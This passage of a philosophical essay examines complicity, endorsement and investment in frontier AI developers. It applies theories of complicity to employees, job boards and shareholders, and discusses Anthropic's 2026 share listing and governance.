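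That seems doubtful because the second half of the formula leaves out badness. It adds as much blame for sharing the purpose of a parking fraud as for sharing that of a massacre. Taken literally, it also gives a positive score to someone who shares the purpose but contributes nothing, though Lepora and Goodin don't count such a person as complicit. The formula works better as a list of factors to consider than as a way of calculating blame.

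### Conspiring, collaborating, condoning and benefiting

People often use "complicit" for anyone with a connection to a wrong. Lepora and Goodin's own summary of their book, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), distinguishes complicity from both more and less serious involvement. People who commit a wrong together are all principals, and each is fully responsible for it. People who merely forgive or overlook a wrong may have no effect on it, in which case they are not accomplices. The developer that hides a failed safety test could involve all of these people:

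- Two executives who draw up the plan together conspire. If one of them resigns before the company carries it out, she is still a principal in the conspiracy, but only an accomplice in the deception itself.
- A manager who dislikes the plan but carries out his part of it collaborates, which is a form of complicity. He still collaborates if the company threatened to sack him, though he may be less to blame.
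- A director who finds out a year later and forgives the executives condones the deception. This becomes complicity if it encourages them to do it again.
- A landlord whose rents rise because the company is doing well merely benefits.

Benefiting from someone else's wrong can itself be wrong. Gardner gives the example of a foreign company that makes more money in a country because slaves built the roads there. The company did not help to bring about the slavery, but he thinks that taking advantage of it is arguably a separate wrong. An employee whose equity rises in value because of a deception she knew nothing about is in a similar position.

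The boundary between accomplices and principals also matters for engineers. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* contrasts a researcher who improves a facial recognition algorithm with consultants who set up a biometric database so that a repressive government can track innocent people. The researcher contributes to what the government does, but the consultants do part of it themselves. An engineer at an AI developer could likewise go from accomplice to principal by moving from general research to a project for one customer.

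### The five people

Here is how the three accounts apply to the engineer, the safety researcher, the cook, the shareholder and the subscriber, if we again suppose that the company wrongs everyone by endangering them without their consent.

| | Gardner | Kutz | Lepora and Goodin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Complicit, because her work makes the models more powerful | Complicit, because she means to help build them | Complicit to a high degree |
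| Safety researcher | Complicit if his work helps the company carry on, unless he can justify it by the wrongs he is there to prevent | Complicit if he means his tests to be a step towards release, but not if he is only trying to stop dangerous releases | Complicit to a low degree, and perhaps right to be |
| Cook | Complicit in a small way, because the engineers get more done | Probably not complicit, because she only means to make lunch | Barely complicit, because her help is remote and she doesn't share the company's aims |
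| Shareholder | Probably not complicit, because he bought his shares from another investor | Unclear, because he joins in owning the company but not in building models | Barely complicit, though he wants the company to profit |
| Subscriber | Complicit to a tiny extent, because her fees help pay for the next model | Not complicit, because she only means to translate manuals | Barely complicit, because she contributes very little and doesn't share the company's aims |

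The accounts disagree most about the safety researcher. He thinks the company should not be doing what it does, and he has twice delayed a release, but he has also tested models that the company went on to sell. Gardner would ask whether the tests helped the company to sell them, and Kutz would ask what the researcher was trying to do. Someone can take part in a plan without approving of it, as a navigator did if he guided his plane to Dresden while believing the raid was a mistake. The researcher is like that navigator when he runs his tests as a step towards a release. When he is only looking for reasons to stop one, he is more like an inspector whom the company employs, and he could easily do both kinds of work in the same week.

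The cook is a problem for the causal account. Suppose ten cooks save 1,000 engineers ten minutes each per day by serving lunch in the building. That saves about 167 hours a day, roughly the working time of 20 engineers, so each cook adds as much working time as two engineers would. Gardner can't discount this because the company could easily find other cooks, since he doesn't excuse the arms dealer for that reason. He could say that the cook contributes to the models only through the engineers' choices, but the same is true of a manager who hires engineers.

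On Kutz's account, whether a cook at an AI company counts as a participant depends on how we describe the joint project. She helps keep the company running, though she takes no part in training models. A cook who wears the company T-shirt and talks about "our mission" looks more like a participant than a cook sent by an agency for the day, even if both do the same work.

*Complicity and Conditions of Agency* suggests a better explanation, that a person may be complicit because their professional role depends on the principles of the organisation they work in. The engineer's job exists only because the company plans to build more powerful models, and so does the safety researcher's if it consists of clearing those models for release. The cook would do the same work in a hospital kitchen. This explanation fits the common view that the cook is less responsible, but it also implies that such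 a researcher may be complicit even if he hates the plan.

### A military use of commercial AI

Engineers may also contribute to wrongs that their own employer doesn't commit. *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (Trusilo and Danks, 2024) describes a battlefield assistant from the software company Palantir. In a demonstration video, the assistant used real-time battlefield data and an adapted language model to propose courses of action. The underlying model came from EleutherAI, a research group that had published it for anyone to use. Trusilo and Danks say there is no evidence that EleutherAI designed the model for war.

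A demonstration harms nobody, and planning a battle with software isn't wrong in itself. But suppose an army used the assistant to plan an unlawful attack on a village. On Gardner's account, the researchers who trained the model would have contributed to the attack, through Palantir and then the army. On Kutz's account, they would not be complicit, because they never meant to take part in any attack. For Lepora and Goodin, the researchers' complicity would depend on what they could and should have known.

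Trusilo and Danks argue that developers are responsible for the uses of their systems that they could reasonably foresee, and that it is foreseeable that armies will use almost any civilian AI system. By this standard, nearly every developer bears some responsibility, so we have to look at their precautions to distinguish careful developers from careless ones. Trusilo and Danks recommend testing models for military uses, putting a digital watermark in the weights and monitoring how people use the system. Monitoring will be much harder for a group like EleutherAI that has already given its model away.

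The US Department of Defense has also used Google's AI to analyse images in a programme called Project Maven. It is harder to plead ignorance in this case because Google dealt directly with the military. An engineer assigned to the programme would have known who the customer was, but one who had worked on image recognition at Google years earlier might not have expected the military to use it.

### Risks that come to nothing and wrongs that people dispute

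The worst thing an AI developer might do is cause a catastrophe, which may never happen. Kutz discusses a similar problem in an Alabama case from 1894. The Skelton brothers had set out to kill a man called Ross, and somebody telegraphed him a warning. Judge Tally, a relative of the brothers, telegraphed the operator not to deliver it, and the brothers killed Ross. The court held that Tally was an accomplice if he had deprived Ross of a single chance of survival, even if Ross might not have used it.

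Kutz then imagines that a broken wire had stopped Tally's message. Tally would not be an accomplice under traditional common law. He would be guilty under the Model Penal Code, a set of model laws that some American states follow, of murder if the brothers killed Ross anyway and of attempted murder if Ross got away. Kutz prefers the Code because Tally would have done the same thing with the same intention in every version. Gardner would say Tally had tried to become an accomplice and failed.

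Whether someone can be complicit in an AI developer's wrong before anyone is harmed depends largely on what we think the wrong is. If it is killing people, then on Gardner's view nobody can be complicit in it unless people die. But if it is endangering people without their consent, the company commits it as soon as the danger begins. A bus company that sends passengers out on buses with faulty brakes wrongs them even if no bus crashes, and a mechanic who signs off the brakes shares in that wrong. An engineer who helps release a dangerous model is in the mechanic's position, even if the model never harms anyone.

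Complicity is harder to assess when people dispute whether the company is doing anything wrong. An employee can be complicit without believing that she is, since many people who have helped with terrible projects thought the projects were good. Under Lepora and Goodin's responsibility factor, she has an excuse only if she could not have known better, or if nobody could expect her to have found out. It is difficult to judge whether she meets either condition when well-informed people disagree about the company.

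Someone who is undecided about whether a company is doing wrong can treat complicity as a risk. If she thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the company is doing something seriously wrong, by helping she takes a 30 percent chance of being complicit in it. This is a reason to turn down the job, though other reasons may outweigh it. She can also judge particular acts separately. People who disagree about whether anyone should build superintelligence can usually agree that a company should not lie to a regulator, so she can refuse to help with such a lie without settling the larger question.

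### When complicity prevents something worse

Lepora and Goodin think it can be right to be complicit. Their main example is the aid effort in the camps for Rwandan refugees after the genocide of 1994. More than two million people had fled the country. The armed forces that had carried out the genocide took control of the camps and used the refugees as human shields. In July 1994 cholera broke out among 850,000 people at Goma, in what was then Zaire, and Lepora and Goodin say it killed more than 80,000 in ten days.

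Aid organisations could reach the sick only by working with the men who ran the camps. These men stole supplies and gained authority from the arrangement. The United Nations refugee agency asked militia leaders to list the people who should receive food. Lepora and Goodin conclude that the aid organisations were complicit in the abuse of the refugees, because they knew they were strengthening the people responsible. They also conclude that the organisations were right to provide medical help at the height of the epidemic. They think an organisation should refuse to help in other cases, where its contribution to the wrong would outweigh the good it could do.

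Mellema (2016), in *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, argues that doing what makes someone an accomplice is always blameworthy. He would therefore have to blame a nurse who treated cholera patients at Goma or deny that she was an accomplice. Gardner finds it hard to say whether complicity can be justified or whether the word covers only help that can't be. Lepora and Goodin say that complicity can be right. Their way of using the word has a practical advantage, because a nurse who admits that her supplies also reach killers has a reason to keep looking for another way to deliver them.

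They also distinguish contributions by how much the abuse depended on them. Letting the militias settle in the camps at the beginning was essential, since separating them from the civilians afterwards was practically impossible. Food and water may or may not have been essential. Similarly, a person who helps to found a dangerous AI company may contribute something that nobody can later undo, while a safety researcher who joins when it already has thousands of staff contributes much less.

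If that researcher's results keep dangerous models off the market, his complicity may well be worth it, but that could change. The camps lasted for two years, and an argument that held at the height of the epidemic would not automatically have held for the whole period. Similarly, two delayed releases are a weak reason to stay at a company that has since started to ignore its testers.

*The AI Ethicist's Dirty Hands Problem* (Sætra, Coeckelbergh and Danaher, 2023) discusses a similar choice for AI ethicists. An ethicist who thinks that large technology companies do harm can take their jobs and money and try to change them from inside. She would be close to the people who make decisions, but she might also strengthen the company, which could point to her as proof that it takes ethics seriously ("ethics-washing"). If she stays outside, she keeps her independence, but powerful people may ignore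 her. Sætra, Coeckelbergh and Danaher want some ethicists inside and others outside, but they put more hope in outside pressure and government regulation. They worry that if every ethicist joined, the companies would gain power and legitimacy without solving the problems.

An AI developer's ethicist has a weaker excuse than the nurse at Goma. The nurse could save a patient whether or not the militias cared about her opinion, but an ethicist who only gives advice does good only if the company follows it. A safety researcher who can delay a release has an excuse closer to the nurse's.

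Sætra, Coeckelbergh and Danaher also say that an ethicist who stays outside has a clear conscience. Gardner would not always agree, because he thinks a person can be complicit in a wrong by failing to prevent it. He accepts that failing to prevent a wrong often doesn't make someone complicit, partly because people are usually better placed to prevent their own wrongs than other people's. But an ethicist might be complicit if she turned down a job with a real power of veto and the company then released a model she would have stopped.

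One paper suggests that ethicists imagine challenging the company they work for, first in private and then in public, and ask whether it would listen, ignore them or punish them. Its example is Timnit Gebru, who was "seemingly forced out of her job" at Google after she co-wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models. An employee who expects the same treatment might still do some good by taking evidence to a regulator or a journalist, but she shouldn't use the hope of influence inside the company to justify years of ordinary work.

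## What joining or backing a company says about it

Before he joined Anthropic, Joe Carlsmith worried that people would trust the company too much because of him. He had spent years writing about the danger of AI, so an outsider might reasonably think that Anthropic must be safe if he was willing to work there. That trust could do harm even if he did excellent work and never took part in anything wrong.

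Endorsement is the approval of a company that an act expresses, or that people reasonably take it to express. It's easy to confuse three things here:

- what the person means by the act;
- what observers can reasonably infer from it;
- what the company gains in reputation.

Any of these can occur without the others. Suppose an engineer thinks a developer is humanity's best hope and takes a job there on a secret project without telling anyone. She means to support the company, but nobody can infer anything from her choice, and the company's reputation stays the same.

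Suppose a safety researcher joins an AI company only because its office is near his sick mother. His old tutor, who doesn't know about the mother, reasonably infers that the researcher approves of the company. The tutor already despises the company, so he thinks less of the researcher and no better of the company.

Finally, suppose a critic attacks the company's plans in a lecture at its office, and the company posts a photograph of her shaking hands with the chief executive. She didn't mean to express approval, and nobody who knew about the lecture would think she did, but some customers see only the photograph and think better of the company.

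What a person means by joining a company matters mainly for judging her character. If observers infer something false from her choice, she has a reason to correct them, because she is misleading them even if she didn't intend to. The company's gain in reputation may help it hire staff or persuade politicians to leave it alone, so she should count that among the effects of taking the job.

People learn something from a choice only if they think the person knows something relevant and might have chosen differently. The subscriber's $20 a month suggests that the chatbot is good at translating manuals, and the shareholder's purchase suggests that he expects to make money. Neither is much evidence about safety. But people may treat the safety researcher's decision to work there as an expert's judgment of the company's safety, since he understands the danger and could work elsewhere. He may do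 more for the company's reputation than the pretraining engineer does, even though he contributes much less to its models.

### When joining is evidence

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a certain developer is careful. She believes that researchers who worry about AI accept 60 percent of offers from careful developers and 20 percent of offers from careless ones. She then hears that one of these researchers has accepted an offer from this developer. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the new probability that the developer is careful:

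(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 0.75

The next table changes only the invented acceptance rates.

| How worried researchers choose | Offers accepted from careful developers | Offers accepted from careless developers | Outsider's new probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| They strongly prefer careful developers | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| They prefer careful developers, but every developer pays extremely well | 90% | 70% | 56% |
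| They join any developer that offers them safety work | 40% | 40% | 50% |

In the last row, the outsider learns nothing, because the researchers would have joined a careless developer just as readily. High pay also makes a decision to join less informative, since it attracts people who would otherwise have refused.

The outsider can also go wrong by counting only the people who join. A company will usually announce its famous recruits, but the people who turned it down may never mention it. With the rates in the first row, each acceptance multiplies the odds that the developer is careful by 3, and each refusal halves them. Three acceptances raise even odds to 27 to 1, or about 96 percent. But if seven other researchers refused offers, the odds are only 27 to 128, or about 17 percent.

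Five recruits may also provide fewer than five independent pieces of evidence. If four of them joined because they admired the first, the outsider's estimate should stay at 75 percent. This is a serious problem in a field where many of the worried researchers know one another.

If worried researchers choose Anthropic over its rivals, that is evidence that Anthropic is more careful than those rivals, but much weaker evidence that it is careful enough or that the world is better off with it. Coxon, for example, resigned despite thinking Anthropic was by far the most responsible developer.

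### How much a disclaimer can cancel

Carlsmith published a long essay about his move to Anthropic, partly so that people who cared could see how much he was endorsing. He said his choice carried some signal, because he felt better about Anthropic's attitude to safety than about some competitors'. But he didn't endorse everything the company had said or done. He thought he was substantially more worried about misaligned AI than Anthropic's typical leader or employee, and that he might have pushed harder for regulation. He would not feel obliged to defend the company in future, or to speak out whenever he disagreed with it.

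Partial endorsement is common. A voter may support a candidate for his tax policy while detesting his views on immigration. Liberman, in *But I Voted for Him for Other Reasons!*, discusses a "doctrine of double endorsement", under which a person may sometimes back something for its good features while opposing its bad ones. In practice, though, other people see the vote but not the reasons for it.

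Carlsmith's essay gives his reasons, but only to those who read it. Researchers deciding where to work will probably read it, while a politician may hear only that a philosopher who worries about extinction has joined Anthropic. Even its readers can disagree about its message. One told Carlsmith that the passages in bold gave a very different impression from the rest.

The essay also can't cancel the part of the signal that is true. If Carlsmith would have been less willing to join a more reckless company, his decision is some evidence about Anthropic whatever he writes afterwards. The disclaimer may itself improve the company's reputation. Carlsmith warns in the essay that Anthropic might help to cause human extinction, and he showed the essay to the company's communications staff before publishing it. Readers may reasonably think better of a company that lets a new employee write that.

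The disclaimer still has some value because it is far more specific than the usual line about views being one's own, and it makes Carlsmith harder to quote as a satisfied supporter. But it tells people only what he thinks, and the company may act on other views. Another reader suggested asking Anthropic's policy team whether they agreed with statements like his and planned to put them to policymakers. If they did, outsiders would have much better evidence about the company than one employee's essay can give.

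A disclaimer also becomes less useful over time. Carlsmith wrote his in November 2025, three months before Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Since he had said he wouldn't comment on every disagreement, silence about a later decision like that one wouldn't by itself show that he approved. But silence can be wrong for other reasons. *Silence as complicity and action as silence* (2024) gives the example of people in a company who know about negligent or criminal activity and say nothing. Having announced in advance that one's silence doesn't mean approval would be a poor excuse in such a case.

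Former employees' silence is even harder to interpret when the company has paid for it. In *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, the forum user Raemon (2024) guessed that most of the first group of alignment researchers to leave OpenAI had signed agreements not to criticise it. If so, their silence was almost no evidence that they had left on good terms.

### The dispute over 80,000 Hours' job board

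Raemon's main complaint was about the job board that 80,000 Hours runs for people who want to work on the world's most serious problems, which included jobs at OpenAI in July 2024. Raemon thought that OpenAI had shown itself to be manipulative and reckless, and that the board was giving it free marketing and recruits. One piece of evidence was that OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the control of superintelligence but, according to Raemon, provided nowhere near that much and then disbanded the team.

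Raemon accepted that some people might be right to work at OpenAI. But they would need a clear plan, political skill and the strength to resist their colleagues' influence, and a public job board can't check whether its readers have any of these. A later commenter went further and said that listing jobs at any leading developer gave it effective altruists' "seal of moral approval". He wanted the movement to stigmatise the whole industry instead.

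Conor Barnes, who manages the job board, agreed that OpenAI had been manipulative and said he had lost confidence that it would prioritise safety. But he did not consider a listing an endorsement of the organisation. The job board had recently narrowed its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work, a small share of the jobs OpenAI advertised. Barnes defended security work even at a reckless company, as the charity's career advice did. He also said that 80,000 Hours would not list a harmful job on the grounds that its readers might do less harm in it than other people would.

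80,000 Hours draws the same distinction in its job board's published policy, writing that "we endorse the role, not the organisation" and that a listing doesn't mean it approves of the organisation's mission or other jobs. It also warns job-seekers that working for a harmful organisation may unintentionally signal support for harmful work.

Barnes's distinction is sound in principle, because a good job can exist at a bad company. It works best for security jobs, since a security engineer can protect a model whether or not her managers care about extinction. It works less well for alignment research, which may depend on the company supplying computers and acting on the results. Endorsing an alignment job therefore requires some trust in the company, and the broken promise Raemon described is a direct reason not to trust it.

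80,000 Hours says it normally spends less than a minute checking an individual role for its job board when it already knows the organisation and the type of work. That may be enough to tell a security job from a sales job, but it isn't enough to find out whether an "alignment" team mostly makes the chatbot easier to sell.

The critics have a good case that a casual visitor could easily take a listing as praise for the employer, since the board described its jobs as "handpicked" to help people tackle the world's most pressing problems. As recently as February 2024, a member of the charity's staff had defended listing non-safety jobs at AI developers, arguing that they could be the best career step for some readers. Someone who remembered this might not notice that the policy had changed.

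Some evidence suggests that people misread the 80,000 Hours job board. An earlier critic asked effective altruists on Twitter whether they knew that the board included jobs meant mainly for building skills and connections, and that these jobs were not marked. Of 140 respondents, 55 percent had not known and thought it mattered. The sample was self-selected, and the poll asked about the purpose of the jobs, not approval of the employers. One participant in the 2024 dispute said he would soften his criticism if a survey found that fewer than 10 percent of visitors thought 80,000 Hours was more or less endorsing the organisations. Such a survey would be more useful than further argument about what 80,000 Hours intends the board to convey.

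Another critic doubted that the listings could help even if the jobs were good. The critic argued that OpenAI is so famous that anyone who learned from 80,000 Hours that it was hiring would probably not be a strong candidate. The listing would mostly persuade people who already knew about OpenAI but were hesitating, and would do so because they trusted 80,000 Hours. The critic thought a disclaimer could even make the job more attractive, because readers would assume that only an exceptional opportunity could justify listing it.

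That argument leaves out the value of sorting vacancies. A security engineer may know OpenAI well without knowing that one of its hundreds of vacancies involves protecting the models from theft. But the argument does show that the job board has to take its own reputation into account, since that reputation is why many readers follow its advice.

Barnes revised the job board's disclaimers after the exchange, and has since written that the board's layout and published answers let it share useful jobs "without too much risk of misunderstanding". A commenter had suggested separating jobs at organisations that 80,000 Hours supports from jobs at organisations it doesn't. Separating them would fit Barnes's distinction better than a note that readers may never open. Removing every OpenAI job would send the company a clearer message, but might also mean that some good security engineers never apply.

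### Dissociating oneself when it changes nothing

So far, endorsement has mattered because of its effects on other people. Now suppose the engineer resigns. An equally good applicant replaces her within a week, nobody outside the company notices, and the next model's release date doesn't change. Did she have any reason to leave?

In *Symbolic protest and calculated silence*, Hill (1991) observes that some people admire a person who denounces an injustice at some risk to herself, even when she has no hope of stopping it. Others think she is foolish to take the risk, and suspect that she only wants to be, or look, morally "pure". Hill finds the second attitude easy enough to understand, since it judges acts by their probable results, and treats the admiration as the philosophical problem to be explained.

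One explanation starts from what group membership means. Suppose a tennis club refuses to admit Black members and has a long waiting list of people who don't mind. A member who resigns won't change the policy. But as long as she stays, she is one of the people who play together on those terms, and a Black neighbour could fairly ask how she can be one of them. What she owes her neighbour gives her a reason to leave, even if nobody else ever learns why she left.

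The engineer may have a similar reason. If her company wrongs everyone by endangering them without their consent, she can refuse to take part. This reason depends on the company doing wrong, so someone who thinks the company is making the best of a bad situation has no such reason to leave.

The obvious objection is that she is protecting her own integrity. Thau (2023) makes this objection forcefully in *What's the point of protest?*, which discusses the Iraq war protesters who used the slogan "Not in Our Name". Thau reads the slogan as accepting a special responsibility to stop their own government, and says they should have tried harder. The movement faded after 2003, and the war killed more than 300,000 people. Thau thinks any integrity the protesters preserved by expressing disapproval "means nothing next to this".

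A defender can reply that a protest needn't be about the protester. A person can protest because a wrong calls for a response, whether or not she expects to achieve anything. The Blog of the APA's *Radical Protest and Moral Justification* (2025) notes that many people think of protest mainly as a demand for change. By that standard, a protest that changes nothing has failed. But people also respond to things they can't change. It would be odd to accuse a man of going to a friend's funeral only to feel like a good friend, even though his going can't bring her back.

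Violent resistance raises a harder version of the same puzzle. Many people think a victim may hit back at an attacker even when she can't stop him, although self-defence normally justifies only harm that might help protect the victim. In *Futile Resistance as Protest*, Flanigan (2023) notes that philosophers usually explain this as defence against a second threat. His title suggests a simpler explanation, that she is protesting. Resigning is easier to justify than hitting someone, because the engineer harms nobody by leaving quietly.

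The reply answers the charge of vanity but not Thau's point about priorities. If the engineer could do more by taking evidence to a regulator, a quiet resignation is a poor substitute. Coxon, by contrast, used his resignation to warn a very large audience, so it was not a futile gesture.

Dissociation is therefore a better reason for leaving when staying would do little good. It may be reason enough for the engineer, whose departure changes nothing, and perhaps for a subscriber who could switch to an equally good chatbot. It is a much weaker reason for the safety researcher who has twice delayed a release, because his replacement might let a dangerous model through.

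## Investing in an AI developer

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, and trading began on the 19th. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion. The company raised another $26 billion through a private placement, a sale to selected investors, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Ordinary savers received about 15 percent of the shares in the public sale, Hughes reports in *Anthropic's IPO attracts $120 billion in retail demand, surpassing SpaceX*, and more than 360,000 people requested shares through the broker Robinhood alone.

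A saver who thinks Anthropic endangers everyone might worry that her $10,000 will pay for the next model. That depends partly on who sells her the shares.

### Where the money goes

When a company issues new shares, in what economists call the primary market, the buyers' money goes to the company. When an investor sells existing shares, in the secondary market, the money goes to that investor. A retired teacher who buys ten shares through a broker after the company's listing therefore pays another investor, and the company receives nothing.

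Most of the shares sold in the November offering were new shares issued by Anthropic. A week beforehand, Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO* that the founders were also selling $1.75 billion of their own shares in the offering, and Anthropic gets none of the proceeds from those. So about $215 of a $10,000 purchase went to the founders and the rest to the company, before bank fees.

The saver's $10,000 was about one part in eight million of the $81.3 billion Anthropic raised, and even that exaggerates the difference she made. Investors ordered six to seven times as many shares as were on offer, according to Lim (2026), in *Anthropic’s listing draws massive interest from S’pore retail investors*. Over half of the roughly 1,200 institutions that placed orders got no shares. Without her, another investor would have bought her shares and Anthropic would have raised the same amount.

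Her order could still have helped a little by letting the banks set a higher price. Suppose 10 percent more demand would have raised the price by 1 percent. Hughes reports over $500 billion of orders from institutions and at least $115 billion from small investors. On these figures, an extra order of $10,000 would have increased the proceeds by about $130.

The offering as a whole matters much more. Anthropic had nearly $132 billion in cash at the end of September, so it wasn't about to run out of money, but that covered only about 15 percent of its long-term commitments. The two share sales raised the figure to more than a quarter. If nobody had wanted the shares, the company would probably have had to borrow more or build less. However, orders were six times the supply, so shares would have gone unsold at that price only if more than five-sixths of the demand had disappeared.

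### How divestment is supposed to work

Divestment means selling shares in a company one objects to. The sale takes no money out of the company, so it can work only indirectly. In *The Impact of Impact Investing*, Berk and van Binsbergen (2025) describe two possible routes. The new owners might push the company to behave better, but this is unlikely because the shareholders who cared were the ones who sold. The other route is through the cost of capital, the return a company has to offer investors to get their money.

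If a share costs $100 and earns its owner $10 a year, the return is 10 percent. If enough people sell to push the price down to $80, a new buyer earns 12.5 percent. The company now has to offer 12.5 percent to anyone who buys new shares, so it drops a project that would have earned 11 percent. If it drops enough such projects, it grows more slowly.

Everything depends on how far the price falls. In a presentation of the same research, Berk and van Binsbergen (2023) estimate the effect with a standard model of the stock market. Some investors refuse to hold "dirty" shares, and the rest care only about the average return on their portfolio and how much it varies. The dirty companies' cost of capital then rises, compared with that of the other companies, by approximately:

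*M* × *V* × *g* ÷ (1 − *g*) × (1 − *r*²)

- *M* is the extra return that investors expect from shares over a safe investment, which they put at 6 percent.
- *V* is the dirty companies' share of the stock market, 27 percent.
- *g* is the share of investors' wealth that belongs to people who refuse dirty shares, 2 percent.
- *r* is the correlation between the returns on dirty and clean shares, 0.93, where 1 would mean that they always rise and fall together.

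Putting these numbers in gives:

0.06 × 0.27 × (0.02 ÷ 0.98) × (1 − 0.93²) ≈ 0.00004

The estimated increase in the required return is 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 of a percentage point. A project that previously had to earn 10 percent would now have to earn 10.0044 percent, and hardly any company would cancel a project over that. The effect is so small mainly because clean and dirty shares are good substitutes. When one investor sells a dirty share, another will buy it at a very slightly lower price.

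If a third of investors refused to hold shares in companies they objected to, those companies' cost of capital would rise by only about 0.11 percentage points. Berk and van Binsbergen think socially conscious investors would need to own more than 80 percent of the market to have a significant effect. They also studied companies that joined or left an index of socially approved American firms between 2002 and 2021. Share prices rose by 0.24 percent when companies joined, which is too little to distinguish from chance.

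AI developers could be different, since their shares may move less closely with the rest of the market. Suppose they make up 3 percent of the market and the correlation is only 0.5. If 2 percent of investors refuse to hold them, the formula gives an effect of 0.28 basis points. The lower correlation makes the effect larger, but other investors have fewer shares to absorb. The formula assumes that the shunned shares are about as volatile as the whole market. If they are three times as volatile, the effect is nine times as large, but still tiny at about 2.5 basis points.

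The model leaves out some ways in which divestment could work. An AI developer pays its staff partly in shares, so a lower share price would make its job offers less attractive, though a change of a few basis points would have little effect. A public divestment campaign might also persuade politicians to regulate the industry, but that effect would come from the publicity, so a saver who sold her shares quietly would add nothing to it.

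### Selling or voting

Berk and van Binsbergen recommend that socially conscious investors buy shares and vote them. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares this with selling shares. In its model, a company does damage *h* to the public unless it spends *d* to become clean, so it should become clean if *h* is greater than *d*. Some investors are selfish, and others give some weight to other people's welfare.

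Suppose an AI developer could delay a dangerous model. The delay would cost its shareholders $10 billion and spare the public $50 billion of harm, a net benefit of $40 billion. A shareholder who owns one billionth of the company would lose $10. Even if he gives other people's welfare only a millionth of the weight he gives his own, the benefit counts for $40,000 in his decision, so he votes for the delay. If most shareholders care at least this much about other people, the company does what is best for society.

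Selling works less well in the model. When responsible investors sell, selfish ones buy more, which partly offsets the effect on the price. Investors also sell only if they care enough to bear the cost, and that depends on what others are doing. Unless the most responsible investors are themselves willing to pay most of the cost of cleaning up the company, nobody sells and no company changes. Selling can also do harm by pushing companies into changes that cost more than they are worth.

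If most investors are purely selfish, voting achieves nothing and selling is the better strategy, though selling usually doesn't produce the best outcome. The case for voting also assumes that shareholders get a binding vote on the question that matters. In reality, putting a proposal to shareholders costs money, and a single small investor has little reason to pay.

Broccardo and colleagues also assume that everyone knows how large the damage is, which is a serious problem when applying the model to AI. A shareholder may care deeply about other people and still vote against the delay because he thinks it would let a more reckless rival take the lead.

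### What an Anthropic shareholder can vote on

The public can't win an ordinary vote at Anthropic because the founders hold a special share. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that the seven founders hold it through a separate company, in which each has one vote on how to use it. If a simple majority is enough there, four people can outvote every other shareholder. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, also give their founders shares with extra votes, so a small investor has little control over those developers either.

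The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to keep Anthropic's founders and investors from putting profit first. It has five trustees, according to the company's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, and NPR reports that they can appoint four of the seven directors, while the founders effectively choose the other three. The trust doesn't run the company, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that it can't dismiss Dario Amodei directly. It would have to appoint directors willing to do so.

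The trust's power is useful only if its members are willing to confront the company over safety. thezvi thinks it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of AI, told The Verge that he doesn't have strong hopes for the trust now that Anthropic has gone public. *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes him and a former employee who doubted that the trust has any meaningful power. Neither comment shows that the trust would fail in a crisis. The trust can replace a majority of the board, which is considerable power on paper, so the doubt is mainly about whether its members would use that power.

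The founders and shareholders can also get rid of the trust. NPR reports that this would take the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote of the shareholders with voting rights, so any one founder can block it.

Under the previous rules, a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the Long-Term Benefit Trust arrangement, according to a June report by Fortune (2026). AI Lab Watch had complained in a blog post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, that the company hadn't published the details, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the trust could do anything that stockholders disliked. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) found no power to override the trust in the company's pre-listing certificate of incorporation, and guessed that it was in the unpublished trust agreement. The new rule better protects the trust from investors, because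 they can no longer act without the founders.

A shareholder worried about safety might be glad that the public has so little say, because many people who buy shares in an AI developer want it to grow quickly and might vote against every costly delay if they controlled Anthropic. The arrangement makes the company safer only if the founders are more careful than the average shareholder. If they aren't, a shareholder who disagrees with them can do little except complain or sell.

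Investors without votes can still put pressure on Anthropic. If it delays a model and its share price falls, employees lose money and the company finds it harder to raise more money. Amodei said at the listing that Anthropic would not bend to business pressure and would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems are safe. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company's duty to the public might lead some investors to pay less for its shares. Demand was high enough that any such discount evidently didn't prevent a record sale.

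According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will divide into three groups that serve three-year terms once most of the founders have left and their special share has gone. This makes it harder for outsiders to take over the board quickly, but public shareholders are also unlikely to gain much more influence when the founders retire.

### The early backers

Small investors in 2026 had almost no effect on whether Anthropic got funding, but its first investors may have had a large effect. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long warned that AI could cause human extinction, led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and a major funder of AI safety research, also took part.

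Someone worried about AI might back a new AI developer for two good reasons. First, a careful company might not exist without their money. Berk and van Binsbergen argue that investors make the most difference when they fund something ordinary investors would reject, since anything that looks profitable will find money anyway. Second, a worried investor can take the place of one who would press the company to move faster.

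These reasons are hard to combine. If nobody else would have invested, the backer can take some credit for the company's good effects, but also shares responsibility for any harm that comes from its existence. If others would have invested anyway, the backer made much less difference to whether the company exists, and the investment has to be justified mostly by the influence it bought.

Investors had limited influence before the listing. According to loops, those with voting preferred shares elected one of the seven directors. An investor who wanted to keep the trust could also have helped stop the others from ending it. A saver who bought $10,000 of shares in November had neither kind of influence.

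Early backers who change their minds can sell their shares, but the company keeps the money they invested or has already spent it. Helping to start a company therefore requires stronger evidence than buying a few of its shares later, when thousands of other people are waiting to buy them.

### Profiting from a wrong

Suppose the teacher accepts that his ten shares make no difference to what the company does. His daughter might still tell him that he shouldn't make money from a company that gambles with other people's lives. She objects to his profiting from the company, whatever effect his shares have, so he can't answer her by pointing out that another investor would own them if he didn't.

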